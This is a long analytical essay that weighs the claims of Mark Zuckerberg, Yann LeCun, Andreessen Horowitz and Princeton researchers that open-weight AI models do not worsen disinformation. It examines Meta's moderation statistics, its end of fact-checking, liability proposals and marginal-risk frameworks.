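# The case made by open-source AI advocates that open models do not worsen disinformation

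## Zuckerberg's argument that defenders with more computing power will check bad actors

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run and modify the model. Advocates often call such models "open source", though the developer may withhold the training data and code. A closed model runs only on its developer's service.

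Critics worry that open-weight models worsen disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive, unlike misinformation, which lacks that intent. A model that writes fluent text at almost no cost seems very useful for influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway public opinion, usually under false identities. Several of the best-known defenders of open models think the worry is misplaced. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argues that well-resourced defenders with the same models will keep bad actors in check. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, stresses that platforms use AI to fight disinformation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and many open-source developers place responsibility on the people who use models or distribute content. Zuckerberg's argument is the most general of these,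 and the others partly depend on it.

### What changes when the weights are public

Once people have copied a model's published weights, the developer cannot take them back, whatever it later learns about how they are used. A company running a closed service can log requests, notice that one customer has ordered four hundred comments in the voice of a grandmother from Ohio, and ban the account. A developer gets no such record when someone runs its model on their own machine. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can also keep logs, but an operator who wants to stay hidden can avoid them. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo much of that training by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples.

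How much this matters for disinformation depends on which part of an influence operation is hard. The operator first has to produce content, such as posts, pictures, fake personas or a whole fake newspaper. The operator then has to get it in front of people through social networks, search, messaging or news sites, and finally it has to influence what they believe or do. A language model clearly makes production cheaper. It can also help with distribution, since software can run accounts as well as write for them, but it does not supply an audience, and posts that few people read change very little.

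People debating open models therefore talk about marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Disinformation operators could hire writers before language models existed, and they can pay for a closed chatbot now. If a comparable model is already public, one more release may add almost nothing. Academic researchers have turned the idea into a formal framework, but the marginal risk depends heavily on what the release is compared with, as Zuckerberg's own version of the argument shows.

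### The 2024 essay

Zuckerberg set out his position in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he published with a new release of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Most of the essay is about developers, Meta's business and American competitiveness, with a short passage on safety.

Zuckerberg first divides harm into unintentional and intentional. Unintentional harm is harm that nobody running the system wanted, such as bad health advice. He thinks open models are clearly safer against this kind of harm because outsiders can examine and test them. Intentional harm is harm that a bad actor uses a model to cause on purpose. Disinformation is intentional by definition, so outside scrutiny doesn't help much, because a model can pass every inspection and still write good propaganda on request.

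For intentional harm, Zuckerberg proposes a marginal-risk test with search engines as the baseline. Because models learn from information already on the internet, he starts by asking whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with what they can quickly find on Google. This makes sense for a bomb recipe, where the information itself is dangerous, but it fits disinformation badly. Someone running two hundred fake accounts already has enough information but needs text in idiomatic Portuguese, with no two posts alike and an answer for everyone who replies, and a search engine can't write that. It would be fairer to compare open models with hired writers, closed chatbots and the open-weight models already in circulation. Zuckerberg might well be right under that comparison too, but the comparison with Google doesn't show that he is.

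Zuckerberg then separates small actors from states with vast resources. His essay's best-known claim is about the small actors. He would rather live in a world where AI is widespread because, as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more compute (the processing power to run them) will be able to check bad actors who have less. He calls this the balance of power.

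Zuckerberg makes a different argument about states. He writes that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive, and that the main losers would be startups, universities and small businesses. This may be right, but it gives no reason to think anyone would check a state that has the models. The omission matters because election interference by foreign governments is a large part of what people fear. A defender of the essay could partly answer that a government office that runs fake accounts need not have all of that government's computing power. Meta, which would be trying to stop it, expected to own about 350,000 graphics processors by the end of 2024. Meta could therefore have more computing power than the office, though Zuckerberg doesn't say so.

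Zuckerberg connects this argument to social media in only one sentence, where he writes that Meta has secured its networks this way, with its more robust AI systems finding and stopping threats from less sophisticated actors, who often use smaller ones. The words "disinformation", "misinformation" and "election" do not appear in the essay. To read it as an answer on disinformation, one has to assume that the "threats" include influence operations, that what works on Facebook works elsewhere, and that it will keep working once the attackers have Meta's own models.

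### What he told Dwarkesh Patel

It is safe to infer that the "threats" include influence operations, because Zuckerberg had explicitly raised them three months earlier in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024). Patel asked whether a model might deceive its makers. Zuckerberg answered that the deception he worried about most was people using models to generate misinformation and spread it through Meta's networks or others. He said Meta fought such content by building AI systems "smarter than the adversarial ones".

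Zuckerberg also distinguished harms by how fast the other side learns. He said hate speech is not very adversarial, because people aren't getting better at being racist, so Meta's systems can pull ahead. But states that interfere in elections have cutting-edge technology, and they study each technique Meta blocks and return with a new one. He called this an arms race and thought Meta was "at least winning that arms race currently". He therefore applied his reasoning to election interference, but rested it on Meta improving faster than its opponents. How well Meta's detection works is discussed under LeCun's argument.

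Zuckerberg conceded two points under Patel's questioning. Patel said that if a developer adds safeguards by fine-tuning, someone else can remove them the same way. Zuckerberg agreed that some people in bad faith would try, and that this was an issue. Patel then asked how open models would stop someone causing mayhem. Zuckerberg gave the example of software security, where an attacker with a weaker AI will have less success against a system that a stronger AI protects. He also conceded that other threats, such as bioweapons, might not work this way, saying, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that."

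The interview and the essay also differ on why the defender wins. In the interview, the defender has better AI, while in the essay everyone has similar models and the defender has more compute. A company that publishes its best weights gives up the first advantage and has to rely on compute alone.

### What more compute can and cannot do

For greater computing power to be enough against disinformation, a defender must see the content, be able to recognise it as disinformation, and want to act. Computing power helps with parts of this, but a defender can have a great deal of it and still meet none of these conditions.

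Detecting disinformation depends mostly on having access to it. Meta cannot read the messages people send each other on WhatsApp because the service encrypts them end to end, and more computing power would not change that. Meta also does not see what happens in a rival's private groups, or control a fake local newspaper on its operators' own website. It may notice links to the newspaper when people share them on Facebook, but by then many may already have read the content.

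The comparison with software security breaks down because misleading content is harder to recognise than an intrusion. A break-in is a definite event, and when engineers find the hole, one patch can close it for everyone who installs it. But a paid operator and a sincere believer can write the same sentence, and a defender can't tell from the sentence alone who wrote it, what they intended or who paid them. Running a larger model on it for longer won't supply that information. Defenders can check some claims, but for a rumour about this morning's events there may not yet be any evidence to check it against.

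Scale makes this worse. Suppose one post in a thousand belongs to an influence operation, and a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, catches 95% of those posts but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of a million posts, it flags 950 of the operation's 1,000 and 9,990 from ordinary users, so more than nine in ten flags are mistakes. These figures are invented, but Zuckerberg acknowledged the problem to Patel, saying that Meta has many false positives, in which it takes down things it shouldn't, and that people are understandably annoyed.

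A platform with more total compute than an attacker may also have less to use on each post, because the attacker only has to produce its own posts while the platform has to screen everyone's. If the platform has a thousand times the attacker's compute but a million times as many posts, it has a thousandth as much compute per post. This disadvantage is partly offset because reading a post takes less compute than writing one. Zuckerberg suggested in the interview that a model with only a billion parameters could be good at classification. A platform can then save its large models for the posts a small one flags.

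Larger actors may also be unwilling to act, because taking down posts costs a platform money, loses it goodwill, and brings accusations of censorship. A more serious problem for the essay is that the larger actor may be the one lying. A government that deceives its own citizens and has plenty of compute is well placed to "check" smaller actors, including the journalists who contradict it. Zuckerberg told Patel that he stays up at night worrying about an untrustworthy actor, perhaps an adversarial government or a company, with a much stronger AI than anyone else. His remedy is to spread good open models so that the playing field is more even. That would make access to models more equal but leave the difference in compute, which the 2024 essay relies on to keep bad actors down.

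The best reply on Zuckerberg's behalf puts less weight on compute. An operation that wants a mass audience usually has to go through a handful of large platforms, and those platforms hold records of when someone opened an account, on what device, and which other accounts share that device or post within the same minute. Operators can disguise some of these traces, but a better language model does not do it for them. A platform can remove two hundred accounts for having one hidden owner without deciding whether any of their posts are true. Compute is useful here because it lets the platform search for such patterns across billions of accounts. Open weights also help small defenders, since a fact-checking group or a modest forum can build its own detector without sending its users' data to a bigger company. Closing American weights would not affect the Chinese ones that people can already download.

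This is a good reply, and for operations aimed at Facebook or Instagram it gives a reason to think that public weights will not determine whether they succeed. But the protection comes from a platform's control over distribution, which it has whether or not anyone publishes weights, and which does not extend to encrypted chats or sites that the operators own. Defenders also lose access to the developer's logs when an operation moves from a closed model to a downloaded one, and so lose a chance to catch it while it is still producing content.

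### Meta's position since 2024

Zuckerberg never promised to release everything. He told Patel in 2024 that Meta would hold a model back if its capabilities changed qualitatively and releasing it no longer seemed responsible. By July 2025 he sounded more wary. In a post on what he calls personal superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025). He cited the novel safety problems of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in all areas. Over the following year Meta released both open and proprietary models.

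On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg published another essay on the subject, the 6,500-word *The Future is for Everyone*. His whole philosophy now rests on the balance of power, which he applies to jobs, government surveillance and control over superintelligence. His reasoning about misuse is close to that of 2024. He argues that defenders will have more compute and so will get more intelligence out of the same models. He adds that in some cases they will also have more advanced models, which partly closes the gap between the earlier essay and the interview. He discusses cybersecurity and biology in detail but does not discuss disinformation.

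Zuckerberg comes closest to being persuasive in a thought experiment about lawyers. He argues that if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. That may be true in a court, where a judge must hear both sides and each side knows who the other is. An influence operation hides who is speaking, so the other side may not know there is a dispute, and nobody has to listen to the reply. Giving both sides equally good advocates therefore helps less.

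The essay also promises that Meta will build a private mode for its AI agents, in which neither Meta nor any other provider can see a user's information. There are good reasons to want this, and Zuckerberg compares it to encryption on WhatsApp. But it complicates the earlier argument, because it would remove, on Meta's own service, much of the oversight that normally separates a closed model from an open one. An operator could draft fake comments there, and Meta could not read them until they appeared in public. So if private modes become common, releasing weights will hurt defenders less than it does now, because closed services will also have given up some of their ability to see what users do.

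Meta resumed open releases the same day with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. It has 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta made it by distillation, training it to learn from a larger model, the proprietary Muse Spark. According to Nolan in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), Meta also said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

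Meta released the model's weights on 15 October, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The team behind PyTorch, a widely used programming toolkit, announced the same release under a different name in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters and runs on a pair of high-end desktop Macs. Because the weights were going to be public, Meta gave the model additional safety training. It also tested the model under its own framework for "the most severe risks" and found that it met the thresholds for release. The announcement includes no results for disinformation. Fine-tuning can also remove the safety training, using tools much like those Meta recommends in the same post for customising the model.

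By then Meta had a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, which it had released in early September without saying whether it would open the weights, as Ana Maria Constantin reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If the public regularly gets the previous version, Meta's defenders will have both the better model and more compute. That is a stronger position than the one in the 2024 essay, and Meta gets it by withholding its best weights, at least for a while. Zuckerberg is also giving the company's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for future releases. He does not say in the essay whether those criteria will cover content meant to deceive.

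Zuckerberg has been fairly frank about what Meta gets out of openness. When Patel asked in 2024 whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion, he said, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." Outside developers might find cheaper ways to run it, and a 10% saving on spending of tens of billions of dollars or more is worth billions. Meta had already saved billions by publishing its server designs, which the rest of the industry then adopted. He also resented having Apple and Google decide which features Meta could launch on phones, and did not want to depend on a few AI companies in the same way. In Patel's second interview, also titled *Mark Zuckerberg*, from the time of Llama 4, he also worried that rivals were releasing open models only because Meta did, and might stop if Meta stopped.

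One of Zuckerberg's commercial reasons for releasing open models has since weakened. In 2024 he wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. By July 2026, when it published *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, Meta was giving developers access to its models through its own service, the Meta Model API, and in the August essay Zuckerberg described an auction for people who want to pay for more compute. He had told Patel that the decision to give the model away would get trickier if the model became more of the product itself. The licence for Muse Spark Open lets many developers use it free but sets limited commercial terms.

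The argument about defenders could be right whatever Meta's motives. But Meta's release policy is poor evidence for it, because the policy has moved back and forth for reasons to do with business and superintelligence while the case on disinformation stayed the same. Some supporters of open models are also wary of Meta. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Kelvin Chan and Barbara Ortutay, in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026), that Zuckerberg is right that open-source AI matters, partly because shared access helps people protect things like voting systems from AI-assisted hacking. But Lane said that if everyone ends up using AI that Meta designed, only Meta will benefit, even if every one of those systems is fully open.

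## LeCun's argument that AI protects platforms from disinformation

Zuckerberg's claim that Meta was winning its arms race against election interference depends on how well its detection systems work. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has defended those systems in more detail. He made most of his statements on the subject as Meta's chief AI scientist, a research role in which he did not set content policy. He thinks people who worry about AI and disinformation are mistaken about AI's role, because platforms use it to fight disinformation.

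### From "part of the answer" to "the solution"

LeCun was more cautious in 2018, when Facebook was under pressure over suspected Russian election meddling and Zuckerberg had told lawmakers that AI would eventually help. LeCun told a conference in Paris that AI was "part of the answer, but only part", according to Bloomberg's *AI ‘Part of the Answer’ to Fake News, Facebook Scientist Says*. He thought machine learning was already fairly good at blocking extremist videos, flagging possible hate speech and spotting fake accounts. But he called false news the hardest problem and said AI was "nowhere near being able to solve" it, because the systems could not take enough context into account. They could not easily tell a terrorist group's video from a news broadcast showing the same footage.

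The following year a gunman livestreamed the Christchurch mosque shootings on Facebook. Kahn reported in *Facebook Executive Warns AI Video Screening Still a Long Way Off* that LeCun said automatic screening of live video for such violence was "very far from being solved". There were few real examples to train a system on, and a system trained on film scenes instead would also block action movies. Facebook said at the time that it could block 99% of content linked to al-Qaeda. Its systems did well on material they had processed many times and badly on new material, which is a bad sign for detecting disinformation, because so much of it concerns the day's news.

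By September 2023 LeCun was much more confident. At a hearing, Mark Warner, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked him whether the public should trust AI companies to test their own products. LeCun replied that social networks had had side effects nobody predicted, but that platforms now relied heavily on AI to counter election interference, dangerous misinformation and deepfakes. He concluded that AI was "not actually particularly the problem, it's really the solution" (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He added that good people with AI outnumber bad ones and have more resources, which is close to Zuckerberg's argument about compute. His prepared statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), is milder. In it, he accepts that bad actors will try to use new technology to spread misinformation, and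 argues for openness mainly because it speeds up innovation and lets more people test the systems.

He also told the senators that the main issue with misinformation is its dissemination, not its creation. He said that people had had open language models for three years and the harm had not materialised. He repeated this in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* that year, saying there had been no massive use of open models to generate disinformation. He was describing the models of 2023 and earlier, which were far weaker than today's.

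Warner was more worried about volume. People had always been able to manipulate elections and markets, but only case by case, and AI would let them do it in almost unlimited quantity. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified alongside LeCun, doubted that openness was the best way to reduce such harms, because a developer that keeps a model behind its own service can set rules for its use. Better filters partly address Warner's concern, but they don't restore the control that Ding described.

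Senator Angus King asked about watermarks, hidden signals that let a computer recognise AI-made content. LeCun said they were feasible for images, audio and video if the whole industry adopted a common standard, but that there was no easy way to hide one in text. Senator James Lankford pointed out that the United Arab Emirates had also produced an open model, and that Congress could not require the Emiratis to use watermarks. Open weights also make watermarks harder to enforce, because someone who runs a model on their own machine can often switch the watermark off. For text, which is what an operation with hundreds of fake commenters mostly needs, LeCun relied instead on holding the person who posts it responsible.

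### The rise from 25% to 95%

LeCun's main evidence for the power of AI moderation is Facebook's improvement in detecting hate speech. When TIME asked whether he was satisfied with the share that Facebook's AI correctly flagged, he said it was far from perfect, but that automatic detection had been about 25% five years earlier and that the proportion "taken down automatically" in the past year was 95%. He credited the whole improvement to large transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. Facebook had trained them on many languages at once, so they needed few examples in each.

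LeCun's 95% is almost certainly a proactive rate. Of the violating content a platform acted on, this is the share it found before any user reported it. Facebook published a proactive rate for hate speech, and Fortune (2021) reported that AI helped find 97% of what Facebook removed before users flagged it. Most people would take LeCun's figure to mean that Facebook's AI removes 95% of all the hate speech on Facebook. That would be a measure of recall, the share a system catches of all the violating content that exists. A proactive rate can be very high when recall is very low, because it leaves out every post that nobody finds.

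Suppose users post 1,000 pieces of hate speech and the platform removes 100 of them, 95 because AI found them first and five because users complained. The proactive rate is 95%, but AI has caught only 9.5% of the hate speech. Now suppose the platform makes complaining harder, and complaints lead to only one removal. AI still catches 95 posts and the platform removes 96 instead of 100, but the proactive rate rises to 99%.

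Something like this seems to have happened at Facebook. In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave *The Wall Street Journal* internal documents showing that two years earlier the company had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes inflated the apparent success of AI in Facebook's public statistics, according to the summary of the Journal's reporting in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*.

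Facebook's internal estimates were also far lower than its public figure of 98%. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform, and thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3–5%. Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) explains that staff produced such estimates by running the AI tools on a sample of posts, asking human moderators to check the results, and working out from these how much the tools were missing across the platform.

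The internal estimates count views rather than posts, so they don't quite measure recall either, and a few popular posts can change them a lot. But a Facebook data scientist also wrote in 2020 that the company missed 95% of violating hate speech. In Afghanistan, where Facebook had no dictionary of slurs in the local languages, it estimated that it identified 0.23% of hate speech. The multilingual models that LeCun praised may well have improved on this by 2022, but the proactive rate can't show by how much. Some of the shortfall was also deliberate. Insiders told the Journal that Facebook's leaders worried more about taking down too many posts, so engineers trained models to avoid false positives and let more hate speech through.

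Facebook replied that removals were the wrong measure. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that the leaked figures left out other actions, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people, and that the company judges itself by prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, put the prevalence of hate speech at about 0.05%, down by almost half over the previous three quarters. At that rate, someone who sees 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days.

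This is a good reply, because a post that nobody sees does little harm. A platform can leave a post up while showing it to almost no one, so low prevalence is compatible with the leaked estimates. Low prevalence is also better evidence for LeCun than his own 95% figure, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed. A month later Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, credited the fall both to better technology and to changes Facebook had made to reduce problematic content in News Feed. And a platform can measure prevalence only if its reviewers can tell which posts in a sample break the rules.

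### Why success with hate speech does not carry over

Reviewers can often recognise hate speech by reading it, but to recognise disinformation they need to know whether a post is false and whether the person behind it meant to deceive. A post announcing that a polling station has closed early reads the same whether or not it is true, so even a classifier that caught all the hate speech on Facebook could not identify the false version from its text. LeCun himself said in 2018 that AI systems lacked the context to deal with false news, and Bloomberg noted that AI struggled when a correct judgement needed knowledge outside its training data.

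Facebook relied on people for the judgement. It paid outside fact-checkers to investigate claims, and when they debunked one, its software looked for copies and near-copies so that Facebook could label them or show them to fewer people. This is probably the best example of what LeCun had in mind, because one human verdict can cover thousands of posts. But a false claim circulates freely until a fact-checker publishes a verdict on it, and fact-checkers never get to most claims. A language model can also reword the same claim a thousand ways, which makes the copies harder to match, though newer software is much better at recognising paraphrases.

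Hate speech is also easier to catch because, as Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel, the people posting it don't try as hard to evade detection. The improvement LeCun described came between about 2017 and 2022, when people wrote most posts themselves. That improvement doesn't show how well the same systems would do against an operation that can test its drafts on a similar model until one gets through.

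LeCun's argument is more promising for fake accounts, because a platform can find them without judging whether their posts are true. But it would need separate evidence, since the figures for hate speech don't show how well AI detects fake accounts.

LeCun's claim is more plausible now than when he made it. Current language models recognise irony and quotation far better than the classifiers of 2018 did, and those that can search the web can look for the outside evidence the classifiers lacked. They will help more with claims that reliable sources have already covered than with a rumour that is an hour old.

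### Meta's retreat from fact-checking

Meta has since dropped part of the defence that LeCun described to the Senate. In January 2025 it announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which users write and rate. It also said its automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and that it would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less bad content as a result, but said it would also mistakenly remove fewer innocent people's posts.

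Meta's decision to end fact-checking probably matters more for disinformation than its narrower enforcement. Matching software needs a list of debunked claims, and in the United States Meta stopped paying the fact-checkers who supplied it. Community Notes can fill some of the gap, but only when enough users with different views agree on a note, and by then many people may have seen the post.

Meta's enforcement report for the first quarter of 2025 roughly matched Zuckerberg's prediction. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the previous quarter, while bullying and violent content became slightly more prevalent. The report gave no prevalence figure for misinformation, so it doesn't show whether people saw more of it. The policy also makes proactive rates harder to interpret. If Meta waits for users to report lesser violations, its proactive rate for them will fall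 even if the technology is as good as before.

In 2026 Meta has been turning to newer AI models for moderation, as LeCun would presumably have expected. But a better model will only find disinformation if Meta uses it for that purpose. When LeCun said that platforms use AI against misinformation, he was describing company policy as well as technology, and Meta changed its policy within sixteen months.

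LeCun no longer speaks for Meta. He left at the end of 2025, according to TechCentral.ie, and is now executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and a professor at New York University, according to the biographical note in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He has also come to rely less on detection in his argument. In a December 2024 interview, *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source* (Swisher, 2024), he said that the disinformation people had feared before the US elections had not happened, and that nobody needs AI to spread disinformation, "as Twitter has shown us".

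LeCun's keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026 does not mention disinformation. In the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he calls the dangers of open AI very widely overstated and compares limits on access to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. He is more afraid that a handful of American and Chinese companies will filter everyone's information through proprietary models, all of them biased in some way. That is a serious worry, and someone who shares it might accept some extra disinformation to avoid that outcome, but this is a different argument from saying that open models add none.

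### Better detection and more disinformation

Even if Meta's AI were excellent at catching disinformation, that would not show that publishing model weights is harmless, because Meta can run its models on its own platforms without releasing them. Publishing them does help smaller defenders, and LeCun told Swisher that outsiders had made improvements to Llama that Meta would not have thought of. But attackers also get the models and the improvements.

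Suppose an operation posts 1,000 fake comments and a platform catches half, leaving 500 up. An open-weight model then lets the operation post 3,000, while better AI lets the platform catch 70%. Despite the better detection, 900 now stay up. If the platform caught 90%, only 300 would stay up, and LeCun would be right that AI had made things better overall. Even then, fewer might have stayed up if the platform had its improved AI and the operation had no open model. But the operation might have posted just as many comments with a closed model, in which case the open release made no difference. LeCun's figures for hate speech don't show which of these cases is closest to the truth, because they measure neither how much disinformation platforms miss nor how much more of it open models produce.

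## The argument that users and distributors, not model weights, are responsible

LeCun told the Senate that the main problem with misinformation is its spread, and that for text he would hold the person who posts it responsible. Other defenders of open models have developed each point into a full argument. a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues that the law should punish people who misuse a model and mostly leave its developers alone. A group of academics and open-source developers argues that disinformation is already easy to produce but hard to spread, so defences should target its spread.

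a16z argues that users should be liable for harm, and it doesn't ask social networks to do more. The researchers focus on how to prevent harm, and they want social networks to do much of that work. People often merge the two arguments into a single claim that responsibility lies "downstream" of the weights.

### Regulating use instead of development

Matt Perault, who leads a16z's work on AI policy, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that the law should punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate how it is developed. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators don't write a separate code for making hammers. Perault points out that lawmakers never regulated the protocols that carry web pages and email either, though criminals use both. Laws against fraud, deceptive trade practices and civil rights violations have no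 exception for AI, so prosecutors can already apply them, although they may need money and training. He adds that rules on development would cost startups more than they cost big companies with dozens of lawyers, and wouldn't change whether a fraudster is liable.

This position is reasonable for fraud but much weaker for disinformation, which Perault doesn't mention. The hammer comparison works because assault is a crime whatever the weapon, but most political lying is legal in the United States. A candidate can sue someone for defamation, but inventing a story about a new vaccine is generally legal. Better enforcement of existing law would therefore not affect most disinformation.

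In 2026 a16z published *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, which proposes ten principles for courts and legislators. The most important one for open models is a rebuttable presumption that users are liable for unlawful output they prompted. The injured party could overturn the presumption, for instance by showing that the developer deliberately designed the product for wrongdoing. The firm thinks this would protect open source, because developers who are liable for other people's misuse will try to limit what people can do with their models, and so will be less likely to publish them.

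a16z also answers a serious objection, which is that liability should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. That might seem to be the developer, since, as the firm concedes, users can't rewrite a language model's weights. a16z replies that developers under that burden would make their models refuse broad categories of harmless requests. Oddly, the concession is wrong about open-weight models, whose users can rewrite the weights. This actually helps a16z, because once the weights are public the developer has little control over misuse. But before release the developer alone decides whether anyone gets them, and a16z treats a decision to withhold them as a cost of bad liability rules, never as a sensible precaution.

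Under another of the principles, each defendant would pay only its own share of the damages. If a court found an untraceable user 90% at fault for a defamatory video and the developer 10%, the victim could collect only the developer's 10%.

Even if a16z is right about all of this, open models might still make disinformation worse. A toolmaker can be blameless for a burglary that would not have happened without the tool. Perault and the liability guide focus almost entirely on blame and barely address how much harm a release adds.

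a16z's position is compatible with stronger defences on social networks, but its co-founder, Marc Andreessen, is wary of asking platforms to police speech. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he accepts that any service carrying speech will restrict some of it, such as child abuse imagery. But he thinks that once a system for restricting speech exists, governments and activists will keep demanding that it restrict more, as he believes happened with social media. As Fortune (2023) reported, he warned readers not to let "the thought police suppress A.I." To deal with fake videos, he would rather have people use cryptographic signatures to prove that real ones are authentic.

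### Cheap to make, hard to spread

The best-known case for putting defences at the point of distribution comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton. In their 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, they accepted that generative AI makes disinformation much cheaper to produce and may help operators sound more natural in foreign cultures. But they argued that getting a falsehood into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that generative AI does not lower that cost. They wrote in a summary for AI as Normal Technology, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, that it lowers bad actors' costs but gives them no new capabilities.

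Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is an AI-generated image that appeared on Twitter in 2023 and seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other. The local fire department soon debunked it, but it still briefly affected the stock market. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the blue check mark on the account that posted it, which made the account look like a news organisation, and the verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that shared the post. They think an old photograph of a bombing could have worked just as well.

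Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right about that hoax, but a single image is the easiest case for their argument. In an operation with two hundred fake commenters, the text helps distribute the message, because accounts that talk to each other and slowly gain followers look more like people. In discussing entertainment, they themselves observe that on services like TikTok the content matters, not who created it. An operator with no followers could post a thousand different videos there and let the algorithm promote the one that holds people's attention.

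More recent work also suggests that distribution has become less of a bottleneck. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, describes near-zero production costs and expanding opportunities for distribution, and notes that much synthetic content is optimised to rank high in search or exploit algorithmic trends. Getting attention is still harder than generating text, but it's no longer safe to assume that AI doesn't help with it.

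Kapoor and Narayanan have a better argument for why the defences can't be in the model. In March 2024 they pointed out, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, that the malicious part of a phishing email is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. The harm in disinformation can also come from something outside the model's text. They cite research finding that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. So even a model that refused to write anything false could accurately summarise news stories for an operator who then adds the misleading context. The only way to prevent this would be to stop the model summarising news.

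A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to the blanket conclusion, because some, but not all, safeguards make sense inside a model. Kapoor and Narayanan allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, though the harm from political disinformation usually depends on what people do with it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that a closed model's logs are an advantage. They think identifying malicious use afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can compare hundreds of requests from one account with a campaign that has already appeared online. They had no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it. But if it does work, social networks can't fully replace it.

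Stopping disinformation at the point of distribution is also difficult. Educated Guesswork, a technology site, agrees that sophisticated users of open models make it necessary to focus on downstream harm, but adds that malicious AI-generated content is hard to stop once it exists and that nobody can reliably detect much of it. Platforms must also be willing to act against it. Kapoor and Narayanan complained in 2023 that YouTube, Instagram and others had weakened their protections against misinformation, and Meta has since ended its US fact-checking programme.

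### What the evidence reviews found

The most systematic attempt to settle whether open models add to such harms came in February 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. A researcher should:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
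3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Show what open models add, compared with closed models or older technology.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The 25 authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face (the main website for sharing open models), Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative, though they did not write on behalf of their employers. In October 2023, Mozilla had published a joint statement that conceded people can abuse open models but argued that the same is true of proprietary ones, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

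Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found all of them incomplete except a study of child sexual abuse material. For disinformation they chose a 2023 paper by Micah Musser on how much money language models could save propagandists. They thought Musser identified the threat clearly and was open about his assumptions, but found that he did not analyse how effective existing defences were or give adequate evidence of marginal risk. He showed that content would get cheaper, but not that there was demand for more of it, that it would influence anyone, or that open models would help it get past platforms' defences. He also left out the cost of distribution, such as maintaining accounts and avoiding moderation, which Kapoor and colleagues thought would probably exceed the cost of writing.

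"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found six of seven studies incomplete, but it says explicitly that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, only that it can't demonstrate added risk by itself. Only one of the seven concerned disinformation, so the result tells us little about the wider literature on that subject. The paper also made no assessment of its own for disinformation, as it did for non-consensual intimate imagery, where it found that open models add considerable risk. It gives no figures for its view that distributing disinformation would cost more than writing it. The paper established that critics had not yet proved their case, not that open models are harmless.

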